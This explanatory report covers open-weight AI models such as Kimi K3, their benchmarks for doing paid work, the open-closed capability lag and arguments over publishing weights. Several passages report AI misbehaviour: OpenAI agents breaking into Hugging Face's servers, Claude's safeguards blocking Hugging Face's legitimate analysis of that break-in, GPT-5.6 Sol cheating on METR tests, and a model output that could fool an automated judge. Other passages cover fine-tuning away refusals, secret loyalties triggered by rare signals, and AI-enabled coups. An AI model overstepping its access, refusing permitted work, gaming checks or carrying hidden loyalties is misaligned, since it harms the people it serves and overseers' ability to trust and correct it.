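# Open-weight AI models that can do most jobs, and who should have access to them

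## What publishing a model's weights means

An open-weight model is an AI system whose trained parameters, known as weights, anyone can download, change and run. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on machines they control and sell access through a website or a programming interface (an API). These closed models currently make up the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at several months.

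If the lag stays that short, soon after a closed model can do most paid work, anyone with enough computing power will be able to run a comparable one without asking permission. People disagree sharply about whether that would be welcome. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that some models might enable acute misuse if their developers publish the weights, and that others might concentrate a great deal of power if their developers do not.

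### Weights, training and use

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers from one layer to the next. A weight is the strength of one connection between units. When someone types a question, the software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers, and multiplies and adds those numbers layer by layer until it has a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A network with the same layout but random weights would produce gibberish, so whoever has the weights has nearly everything that training produced.

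Developers find good weights by training the model. In the first stage, pre-training, they run huge amounts of text through the network, compare its predictions with the real continuation, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Then, in post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward it for good answers, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. The model learns to decline dangerous requests largely during this stage, so that behaviour is also stored in the weights.

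Running a trained model is called inference, and the hardware and time it takes is inference compute. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but the total grows with every use. Compute per answer is also rising, because "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. The International AI Safety Report attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. A person who downloads such a model can therefore run it, but how well it performs depends partly on how much computing that person can afford.

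Anyone with the weights can also train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. This takes far less skill, money and hardware than building a model from scratch. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, gives the example of users adding a language or cultural setting that the original training text left out. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals.

Distillation does not require access to a model's weights. A developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate them. The International AI Safety Report mentions successful cases with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot directly advance the frontier because it needs an existing teacher, but it does let developers copy some of a closed model's capabilities by paying for its answers.

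A model is only one part of a product. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. An AI agent combines a model with software, called "scaffolding", that lets it plan, use tools and keep notes while it pursues a goal. A developer can publish the model and keep the other software private, or publish both.

### Kimi K3

The largest open-weight model yet is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026).

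That gap between total and active parameters comes from a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary "dense" network, every weight is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. K3 has 896 of these routed experts and uses 16 per token. The division of labour among them emerges from training and doesn't follow human specialties such as law or medicine. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, one of them dense, and two additional shared experts that process every token. About 3.7% of the network is active, compared with only 1.8% of the routed experts, because the active share also includes the shared experts and the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones.

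K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, which saves computation but not memory. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs two operations per active parameter per token, so K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token, compared with 5.6 trillion for a dense model of the same size. But the operator has to keep all 2.8 trillion weights ready, because the next token may go to any of the experts. Moonshot stores most of the weights in a four-bit format, or half a byte each, which comes to roughly 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted, and fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Running the model is much harder. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI recommends linking 64 or more AI chips. It also acknowledges that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best closed models of that month, in overall performance.

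### Open weights and open source

People often call models like K3 "open source", but that term requires more than published weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says an open-source AI system must come with its parameters, the complete code used to train and run it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Everyone must also be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission.

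K3 falls short of this. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that Moonshot published its code and its method of collecting data but not the datasets. The licence falls short more clearly, because some businesses must ask before they use the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Kimi as potentially both open-weight and open-source, which is true only if "open source" means that some code is available. Willison points out that Moonshot itself consistently writes "open weight".

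In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), James Landay calls downloadable weights without the training data "open distribution". Researchers can run and probe such a model, but they cannot study how the training data shaped its cultural assumptions. People don't need the maker's training data to run, retrain, use or misuse a model, however, so the dispute over access is about the weights.

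### Which powers end on publication

Every request to a closed model passes through hardware that its developer controls or has contracted for, so the developer can check who its customers are, scan their requests and close their accounts. When it came out that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, Anthropic said it had banned and reported accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News points out that Anthropic could do this partly because it runs Claude itself.

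The developer can also refuse requests, both by training the model to decline them and by putting filters around it. These safeguards sometimes block legitimate users. OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hugging Face's investigators found that the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable blocked their analysis of the break-in as a suspected attack, so they used open-weight models instead.

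A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the power to change the model or withdraw it once others have copies. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over three million downloads a month, for which no such reversal was possible. Governments can also force a developer to withdraw a model it controls. Stanford HAI describes how a Commerce Department export-control order forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline, and the people who relied on them had no say.

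Most of these powers end once the weights are public. Someone who runs a model on their own machine has no account to suspend, sends no requests to the developer, and can delete the filters. The developer may publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. If Hugging Face takes the files down, people who already have them can pass them on. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as coming with "no undo button". The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point from which anyone could withdraw it.

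Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it keeps only the control it can enforce by contract. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 lets anyone run, modify and sell the model free of charge, except that a business hosting it for others must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if the business and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls that threshold comically low, because almost every cloud company that resells models is above it. Purely internal use is exempt, so a bank can run K3 for its own staff without paying Moonshot or getting its consent.

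Publishing a model's weights therefore weakens the developer's control over price but does not quite end it. On the day K3's weights came out, seven hosts were already selling the model, most of them at Moonshot's own rate of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. These matching prices are weak evidence that the licence keeps prices up, since the hosts had hardly had time to compete. A licence does little to stop a user who means harm, and NTIA observes that licence restrictions are hard to enforce. It adds that legal takedowns work better against large or heavily used models, because these tend to run in commercial data centres.

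A developer who intends to publish a model's weights has to do its safety work beforehand, by choosing the training data, testing the model and perhaps releasing it in stages. Arguments about open weights therefore concentrate on the decision to release, and usually on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what is already possible. NTIA compares a release separately with closed models, with tools that don't involve such models, such as search engines, and with open weights already in circulation. Researchers who try to measure the danger directly look for uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a task when a model helps. The OECD's *AI openness* cautions that marginal risk is relative. If each release is compared with the previous one, each increase in risk can look small while the total harm that society tolerates keeps rising.

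### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

Developers were once much warier of publishing their models, even when their systems were far weaker. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a small version because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in steps and the full weights that November. Early in 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and by 8 March The Verge had reported that the model had leaked online.

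In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model close enough to the frontier that, according to Casper and colleagues, it made independent safety research on such systems possible. OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with gpt-oss. The OECD describes this as a significant shift for a company that had championed the closed approach. By then more than half of all commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) were open-weight. Moonshot began selling access to K3 through its own service in July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. K3 has nearly 1,900 times as many parameters as the model OpenAI hesitated to release in 2019.

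### Three thresholds

"Open-weight models that can do most jobs" could refer to several levels of ability, which models may not reach at the same time. The lowest is doing as well as a competent professional when someone else has defined the task, supplied the materials and fixed a way to grade the result. Most benchmarks measure this.

To match people on whole jobs, a model must do all of an occupation's work to the standard an employer would accept. That includes the parts no one writes down, such as working out what the client wants, noticing that last month's figures were wrong, and knowing when to stop and ask. Small failure rates also compound. If a project has twenty steps and a model gets each right 95% of the time, independently, it completes the project without error only 36% of the time. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and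 Safeguards* reports that in early 2026 agents could complete a variety of software tasks with limited oversight, but could not handle the complex tasks and long-term planning that full automation of many jobs requires. Several stronger models have come out since. One measure between tasks and jobs is the automation rate, the share of real projects on which an AI's result is judged at least as good as a paid professional's.

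The last threshold is parity at a cost below a worker's wage. Suppose each attempt costs *c* in computing and *r* in a person's time to check, and a fraction *p* of attempts pass. If the checks are reliable and failed attempts start afresh, one acceptable result costs (*c* + *r*) / *p* on average. The model is cheaper than a worker only if this is less than the worker's pay for the same result. For example, an attempt that uses a million fresh input tokens and 200,000 output tokens costs 6 dollars at K3's list price. If checking takes a quarter of an hour at 40 dollars an hour and half the attempts pass, an acceptable result costs 32 dollars, compared with 80 for a person who needs two hours at the same rate. If only 15% pass, it costs about 107 dollars and the person is cheaper.

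Publishing a model's weights affects *c* most directly. The owner of a closed model with no close rival can charge nearly as much as the worker the model replaces would cost. Once a comparable model is free to download, anyone with the chips and the right to host it can charge less, and the price moves toward the cost of the computing.

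## How close open models are to doing most jobs

The best open-weight models now handle well-defined computer tasks almost as well as the best closed ones. Both seem much further from doing whole pieces of paid work. In July 2026 the strongest closed model with a published result completed fewer than one in six real freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. Nobody has published a result on those projects for an open-weight model.

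### How three tests grade professional work

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in nine of the industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product. OpenAI selected occupations in which a substantial part of the work is digital and had professionals write 30 tasks for each, or 1,320 in total. In one task, the model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment maker and prepares a price quote in Excel. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. The model gets a single prompt, sometimes with files attached, and produces a finished document. Experts compare it with a professional's version and choose the better one or declare a tie. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

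*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval and two similar tests for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It lists the best GDPval score in February 2026 as 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%.

GDPval-AA, a separate version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses only the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public and leaves out the human work. Every model runs in the same agent software, and another AI model (Gemini 3 Pro, at the time of Brand and Burnham's review) compares the results two at a time. Artificial Analysis turns these comparisons into scores with Elo, the rating system used in chess. On the standard Elo scale, a model rated *D* points below its opponent should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)) of their comparisons, so a model 100 points behind should win about 36%. The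 ratings only rank models against each other, so they don't show whether any model's work would be acceptable to a client.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on projects that clients paid for. Freelancers on Upwork supplied past projects, each with the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. The organisers kept 240 of the 550 projects they first collected. Those kept include product animations, floor plans and a musical arrangement of "Singing in the Rain". According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects took people 28.9 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

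Human judges make the RLI slow and expensive, so its organisers tried replacing them with an AI agent. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, they adjusted the automated judge until its overall pass rate on older models matched the human one, then gave it work from two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. One project shows how GPT-5.5's work could mislead an automated judge. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file. The automated judge still put the models in nearly the right order, which is some reassurance about GDPval-AA, since that test only ranks models.

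Brand and Burnham point out that all these tests give the model one fixed set of instructions and grade one set of outputs. Real work usually involves discussing what the client wants. GDPval also gives the model only the information a task needs, whereas an office worker has to find it among old drafts and other people's files. The RLI does the same, although that is more realistic for freelance work. It leans heavily towards multimedia because evaluators must be able to judge the results by looking or listening. It also excludes physical labour, anything that requires talking to the client, and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. GDPval-AA has the same gaps as GDPval and doesn't compare models with professionals.

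The other test in their review, APEX-Agents, hides the relevant documents among unrelated ones, but it covers only the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Brand and Burnham expect that high scores on all the tests would change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people doing less of the work by hand and spending more time delegating and checking it. They do not expect that a model with high scores could take over a whole profession.

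### Where the scores stand

When the Remote Labor Index (RLI) came out in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.17% early in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's July update added GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%.

Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had graded only 218 of its projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed all the others, its score would have been 14.6%. The later score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 of 240 projects.

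Even Fable 5's better work often fell short. When asked to redesign an engagement ring around a different stone, it produced a far better design than its predecessors had, but the prongs were rounded and too crude for a jeweller to deliver. In Scale Labs' breakdown of earlier failures, 45.6% of the projects were of amateurish quality and 35.7% were incomplete. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

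Fable 5 is also still some way from being cheaper than a person on every kind of project. The Center for AI Safety allowed it up to 150 dollars of computing per project. With a 15.8% pass rate, using the full amount on every attempt would cost about 950 dollars per accepted project, not including the cost of checking. The freelancers' projects cost 633 dollars on average, and half cost 200 dollars or less. Most runs finish under the cap, so 950 dollars is an upper limit, and a business could save a lot by giving the model only the kinds of project it tends to get right.

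No open-weight model appears on the RLI leaderboard, so the evidence on open models comes from easier tests. Kimi K3 did very well on those. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations, and judged it comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that the two leaders that month were Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. The best earlier open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51.

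On the second version of GDPval-AA, K3's rating was 1,668, compared with 1,760 for Fable 5 and 1,743 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the Elo formula, K3 should win about 37% of comparisons with Fable 5 and 39% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, came out three months before K3. It had a rating of 1,190 and would lose to K3 about 94% of the time.

If K3 really is as capable as Opus 4.8, or close to it, it might complete about 8% of RLI projects. That guess is probably too high, because the RLI depends on operating design software and inspecting the result, which the Intelligence Index hardly tests.

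Scores from the autumn suggest that open models are still within reach of the leaders. On Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, a set of 122 tasks from 13 groups of industries, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 56 tasks passed (45.9%). The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 44 and K3 passed 43, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 37. Moonshot's newer Kimi 3.1 Pro passed 53, level with Claude Opus 5.5. With so few tasks, a difference of three or four could easily be luck, and the models also ran in different agent software, but K3's 13-task gap behind Gemini is harder to dismiss.

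The leading closed models have improved quickly on professional tasks with a fixed answer. In February, the best APEX-Agents score was 30%, according to Brand and Burnham. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, but Mercor has since revised the test, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

### How many months open models trail

The open-closed lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day in a period, Epoch finds the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better than the best open model available that day. The number of days since then is that day's lag, and Epoch averages these lags over the period.

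Every score is uncertain, so "clearly better" needs a definition. Epoch repeatedly draws random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open model as having plausibly caught up with an older closed model if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the average lag was four months, or 8 ECI points. A stricter rule, which requires the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, gives a lag of six months.

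The rule matters for Kimi K2.6, which came out in April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model from November 2025, scored 153.5, so on best estimates K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. But the uncertainty around both scores is several points wide, so K2.6 could be counted as having matched Gemini 3 Pro, which would make the lag shorter.

Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The newer estimate doesn't cover K3. K3's weights came out on 27 July, about three months after GPT-5.5, the closed model Artificial Analysis compared it to. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) made a similar calculation using the Intelligence Index and estimated that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June.

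Other evidence suggests that open models are more than four months behind closed ones. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, possibly because developers tune open models more for public benchmarks. Epoch also can't score closed models that companies haven't released.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, tried to measure the effect of tuning. It set thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, on nine public and eight private benchmarks, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 crossed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. By this method, open models trail closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten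 months on private ones. The gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

Part of that difference may have other causes. People who run private tests often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer, so they use other companies that host the same open model, sometimes with small faults that lower its score. A few of the private benchmarks were also partly exposed to closed developers, which would make closed models seem to reach a given score sooner. Still, the public and private results follow the same trend at clearly different levels, and tuning for public tests is the most natural explanation. Tuning can't explain all of K3's results, because K3 also came second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office tasks.

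More specialised comparisons fall between these estimates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months in cyber capabilities. For work in general, four to ten months seems a fair range, and the lower end is based mostly on public tests.

### What a lag means for the length of tasks

A lag of a few months can hide a large difference in ability when progress is fast. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Suppose the frontier's horizon doubles every *d* months. After *t* months it is *H*(*t*) = *H*(0) × 2^(*t*/*d*). An open model that trails by *L* months has the horizon the frontier had at time *t* − *L*, so

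*H*(open) / *H*(frontier) = 2^((*t* − *L*)/*d*) / 2^(*t*/*d*) = 2^(−*L*/*d*).

If horizons double every four months, an open model four months behind the frontier can handle tasks half as long as the frontier model can. With a nine-month lag the ratio falls to about a fifth, so when the frontier model manages ten-hour tasks, the open one manages tasks of about two hours. The same lag leaves a smaller gap if horizons grow more slowly. If they doubled only every seven months, an open model nine months behind would have 41% of the frontier's horizon.

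There is little direct evidence to check this against. A reader commenting on the LessWrong analysis cites a METR result from November 2025 that put the time horizon of Moonshot's Kimi K2 at 58 minutes, on par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier.

Horizons have also become harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

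The formula doesn't apply to freelance projects. On the RLI, models succeed about as often on projects that took people a long time as on short ones. According to the Center for AI Safety, current models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A forecast for the RLI therefore has to use the automation rate itself.

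### Extrapolating the automation rate

Percentages are awkward to extrapolate because they can't pass 100. A common solution is to use odds, the number of successes for each failure, and assume they grow by a constant factor. The automation rate then follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then faster, then flattening as it approaches 100%.

When the RLI launched, the best agent's odds on it were 6 to 234, or 0.026. Fable 5's were 38 to 202, or 0.188, which is 7.3 times as high. About eight months passed between the two results, so the odds doubled roughly every 2.8 months. An automation rate of 50% means odds of 1, which is another 5.3-fold increase. At the same pace, that would take about seven months from July 2026, until February 2027. An open model would reach 50% in June 2027 if open models lag closed ones by four months, and in November 2027 if they lag by nine.

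Small changes in the assumptions move these dates a long way:

| Assumption | Odds double every | Closed model reaches 50% | Open model, 4-month lag | Open model, 9-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch score to Fable 5 | 2.8 months | February 2027 | June 2027 | November 2027 |
| Same, but half the improvement (in doublings) was a one-off gain from better agent software | 5.6 months | August 2027 | December 2027 | May 2028 |
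| Launch score to Opus 4.8, leaving out Fable 5 | 4.4 months | October 2027 | February 2028 | July 2028 |

The only difference between the first and last rows is that the last leaves out one model, which adds eight months. Two dates are enough to calculate the slope of a line but aren't enough to tell whether progress follows that line.

The starting point is also uncertain. With only six successes out of 240, the launch agent's true success rate on projects of this kind could plausibly have been from 1% to 5%. If it was 5%, progress since then has been much slower than assumed in the first row.

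The two results also came from different test conditions. The first agents had a budget of 30 dollars per project and, according to Brand and Burnham, a time limit of one hour. By July the Center for AI Safety was giving each model up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where necessary, a powerful graphics chip. It had also added a second agent that criticises the work and sends it back for revision. Nobody has published how much of the gain came from these changes. The added software and time probably mattered little, because Opus 4.5 already had more of both than the first agents and still scored below 4%. The critic and Fable 5's larger budget were introduced after that test.

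Adding the lag requires another weak assumption, that open models trail by the same amount in design software as in mostly text-based benchmarks. The calculation makes it plausible that an open model could complete half of the RLI's projects by 2028, but it doesn't rule out 2030. Completing half of these projects is also still far from doing half of all jobs.

### From good scores to whole jobs

A 50% success rate is rarely enough for employers. In METR's tests, Kimi K2 completed 58-minute tasks half the time, but it reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to 15 minutes. A person can catch the failures if checking is quick, as it often is with code that comes with tests, but checking a legal analysis or a building plan can take nearly as long as producing it.

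Hallucination, where a model states something false as if it knew it, makes the checking harder. Artificial Analysis measured K3's hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge at 51%, up from 39% for K2.6. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* concludes that K3 makes up more answers even though it also gets more right. The rate counts wrong answers only among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. K3 answered 46% of questions correctly, compared with K2.6's 33%, so wrong answers as a share of all questions rose only from about 26% to 28%. But when K3 doesn't know something, it gives a wrong answer about half the time instead of admitting it, which is worrying because a colleague who did that would need constant supervision.

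Tests with self-contained instructions also leave out tacit knowledge, such as which details matter to a particular manager. Epoch tried to include it by giving models its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. Epoch is a single research organisation and its standard may be unusually demanding, but its test comes closer to measuring job-level competence than the RLI or GDPval. The result is also evidence against reading a 75% score on APEX-Agents as the ability to do three quarters of a lawyer's job.

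*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields where the best models are most valuable, such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, and that tests should focus on those fields rather than the whole economy. Its own test covers only such fields, and the best model scores 12%. This is a sensible way to track the best models, but the test deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance, so it is little help in judging whether models can do *most* jobs.

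Open models can be useful long before they can do most jobs. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) considers GLM 5.3 and K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that produced most of Anthropic's growth. A customer with such a task needs only a model that does it adequately, no matter how much better frontier models are.

Physical work is almost entirely missing from the evidence. The RLI excludes manual labour, and GDPval grades only files, so it covers some of nurses' desk work but not the care they give in person. The nearest result is Epoch's test of furniture assembly, where the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. The models in that test answered questions about 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture and did no physical assembly.

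## The case for publishing by default

No model can do most jobs yet, but companies are already campaigning over whether developers will be free to publish one. Supporters of open release think that developers should normally publish their weights, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show why. Their most widely signed statement is an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, three days before Moonshot published K3's weights. Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral also signed at the start. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X, which Fortune describes as a response to a possible US ban on Chinese models.

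*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credits Microsoft with organising the letter and counts 235 signatories by 2 August. A later copy from Microsoft lists 273, including Google, Amazon, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

Many of the signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and cloud companies rent those chips out. The signatories ask the US government to avoid premature restrictions on open models, expand access to computing for startups and researchers, and leave ordinary distillation alone. The letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing models, so OpenAI and Google could sign it and still keep their best models closed. The long list of signatories is good evidence that the industry opposes a ban, but it gives little reason to expect these companies to publish their own best models.

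### A way out for customers

The economic argument has four steps:

1. If a few companies own the AI systems that do most work, everyone else depends on them.
2. A customer with no comparable alternative has to accept the owner's price and terms, and may lose access altogether.
3. Published weights are an alternative that no company can take back.
4. Publishing therefore limits what the owners can do, even to customers who never leave, because those customers could.

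The letter's signatories expect open weights to create competition among model developers, cloud companies, chipmakers and application makers. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Time in 2023 that the biggest risk was "power and understanding controlled and concentrated in the hands of a few". Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a handful of dominant companies might shape regulation to keep newcomers out. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also sees open models as protection against governments that interfere with access to information or services. The order that took Fable 5 offline shows how suddenly a government can interfere.

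The third step is the weakest. Nobody can take published weights back, but they fall behind newer models. Suppose a published model matches the frontier today, nobody publishes a successor, and the length of task that frontier models can handle keeps doubling every four months. A year from now, the frontier model would handle tasks eight times as long as the published one can. Customers therefore need someone to keep publishing, but a company that publishes one model can keep the next one closed.

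In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which compared open models to Linux, the free operating system that displaced closed versions of Unix. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* reports that the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025 forced a change of strategy. Meta kept its next major model, Muse Spark, closed in 2026. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that Meta cited safety concerns. In August the company published Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, and promised to release the weights of its most advanced model, Muse Spark 1.2.

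A customer who leaves a closed service also has to replace the software around the model. In an interview with Turing Post, Delangue said that comparing open models with closed services is like comparing an engine with a car. He still expects the number of people who train, adapt and run models themselves to grow from a few million to tens of millions, and perhaps to 100 million.

People can worry about concentrated power in AI without wanting every model published. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide who can work at the frontier. But he also takes the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, and he proposes a well-funded research commons rather than "openness at all costs".

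### Seizing power without many helpers

AI that can do most jobs could also do the jobs that political power depends on. Someone who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the ministries and engineers to keep the systems working. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently capable AI would remove the need for these people's cooperation.

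They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state or a general could replace people with AI systems that obey only them. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into models that armies and ministries later adopt. Or a small group could get exclusive access to systems better than any human at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use them to build power until it could stage a coup.

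Publishing weights would help most against the risk that a small group uses its exclusive access to a powerful model to stage a coup. If courts, journalists, opposition parties and rival companies can all run a comparable model, the group no longer has a large advantage over them. How much this helps depends on how close the open models are to the best closed ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that closed models are about six months ahead and treats that lead as protection, because well-behaved closed models would have time to help people prepare for dangerous open ones. But a group planning a coup with a closed model would have the same six-month lead, and possibly a longer one if it used a model that the company had never released.

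Publication would help less with secret loyalties. Outsiders could test the weights for as long as they liked, without the developer's permission. But they couldn't detect a loyalty just by inspecting the weights, and if it appeared only in response to a rare signal, their tests might never trigger it. A ministry might also be running a different version from the one outsiders tested.

Open weights would do very little against a ruler who staffs the army and police with obedient machines, since a citizen's copy of the model doesn't command any troops. Open weights could even make such a takeover easier. A closed developer can refuse to train a model that obeys one person, but a ruler who has the weights can order the fine-tuning without the developer's consent.

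Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI developers enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. Sharing the systems this way would end exclusive access without giving them to everyone. Their account is therefore a strong argument against letting one small group control the best AI, but a weaker one for publishing it.

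### Equal access and the defender's advantage

Zuckerberg makes a broader argument about power in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, his essay of 10 August 2026. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would win in court even when they were in the wrong. He thinks that if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money. Similarly, he argues that one person with superintelligent hacking ability could break into almost any system, but that if everyone had it, AI would find and repair weaknesses everywhere.

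Two equally good lawyers argue the same case before the same judge, so their abilities roughly cancel out. Computer networks are different because a hacker can choose among millions of targets, including systems whose owners rarely update them, and needs only one weakness. Zuckerberg partly accepts this. He says defenders must always have more power and resources than the people they guard against, and he expects them to have more computing power and, in some cases, more advanced models. His balance of power therefore requires defenders to have better access than attackers.

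One of his proposals would make access more unequal. He wants leading AI companies to give the US government unfinished versions of new models, so it can secure critical systems before the public gets the models. That might work well against hackers, but it would also give some officials temporary exclusive access to the most capable AI, one of the conditions Davidson and his co-authors warn about.

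The letter's narrower argument about defenders is easier to accept. Attackers already use advanced AI. Defenders have to simulate attacks to stop them, so they need capable models that won't refuse, as Hugging Face discovered after its break-in. Brookings acknowledges that open models lack the guardrails of closed ones, but points out that those guardrails can also stop people from fixing security holes.

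A closed developer could meet the same need by relaxing its safeguards for approved security teams. Those teams would depend on the developer's approval, possibly in the middle of an attack. That dependence is a good reason to have some capable open model available, though it doesn't have to be the most capable model.

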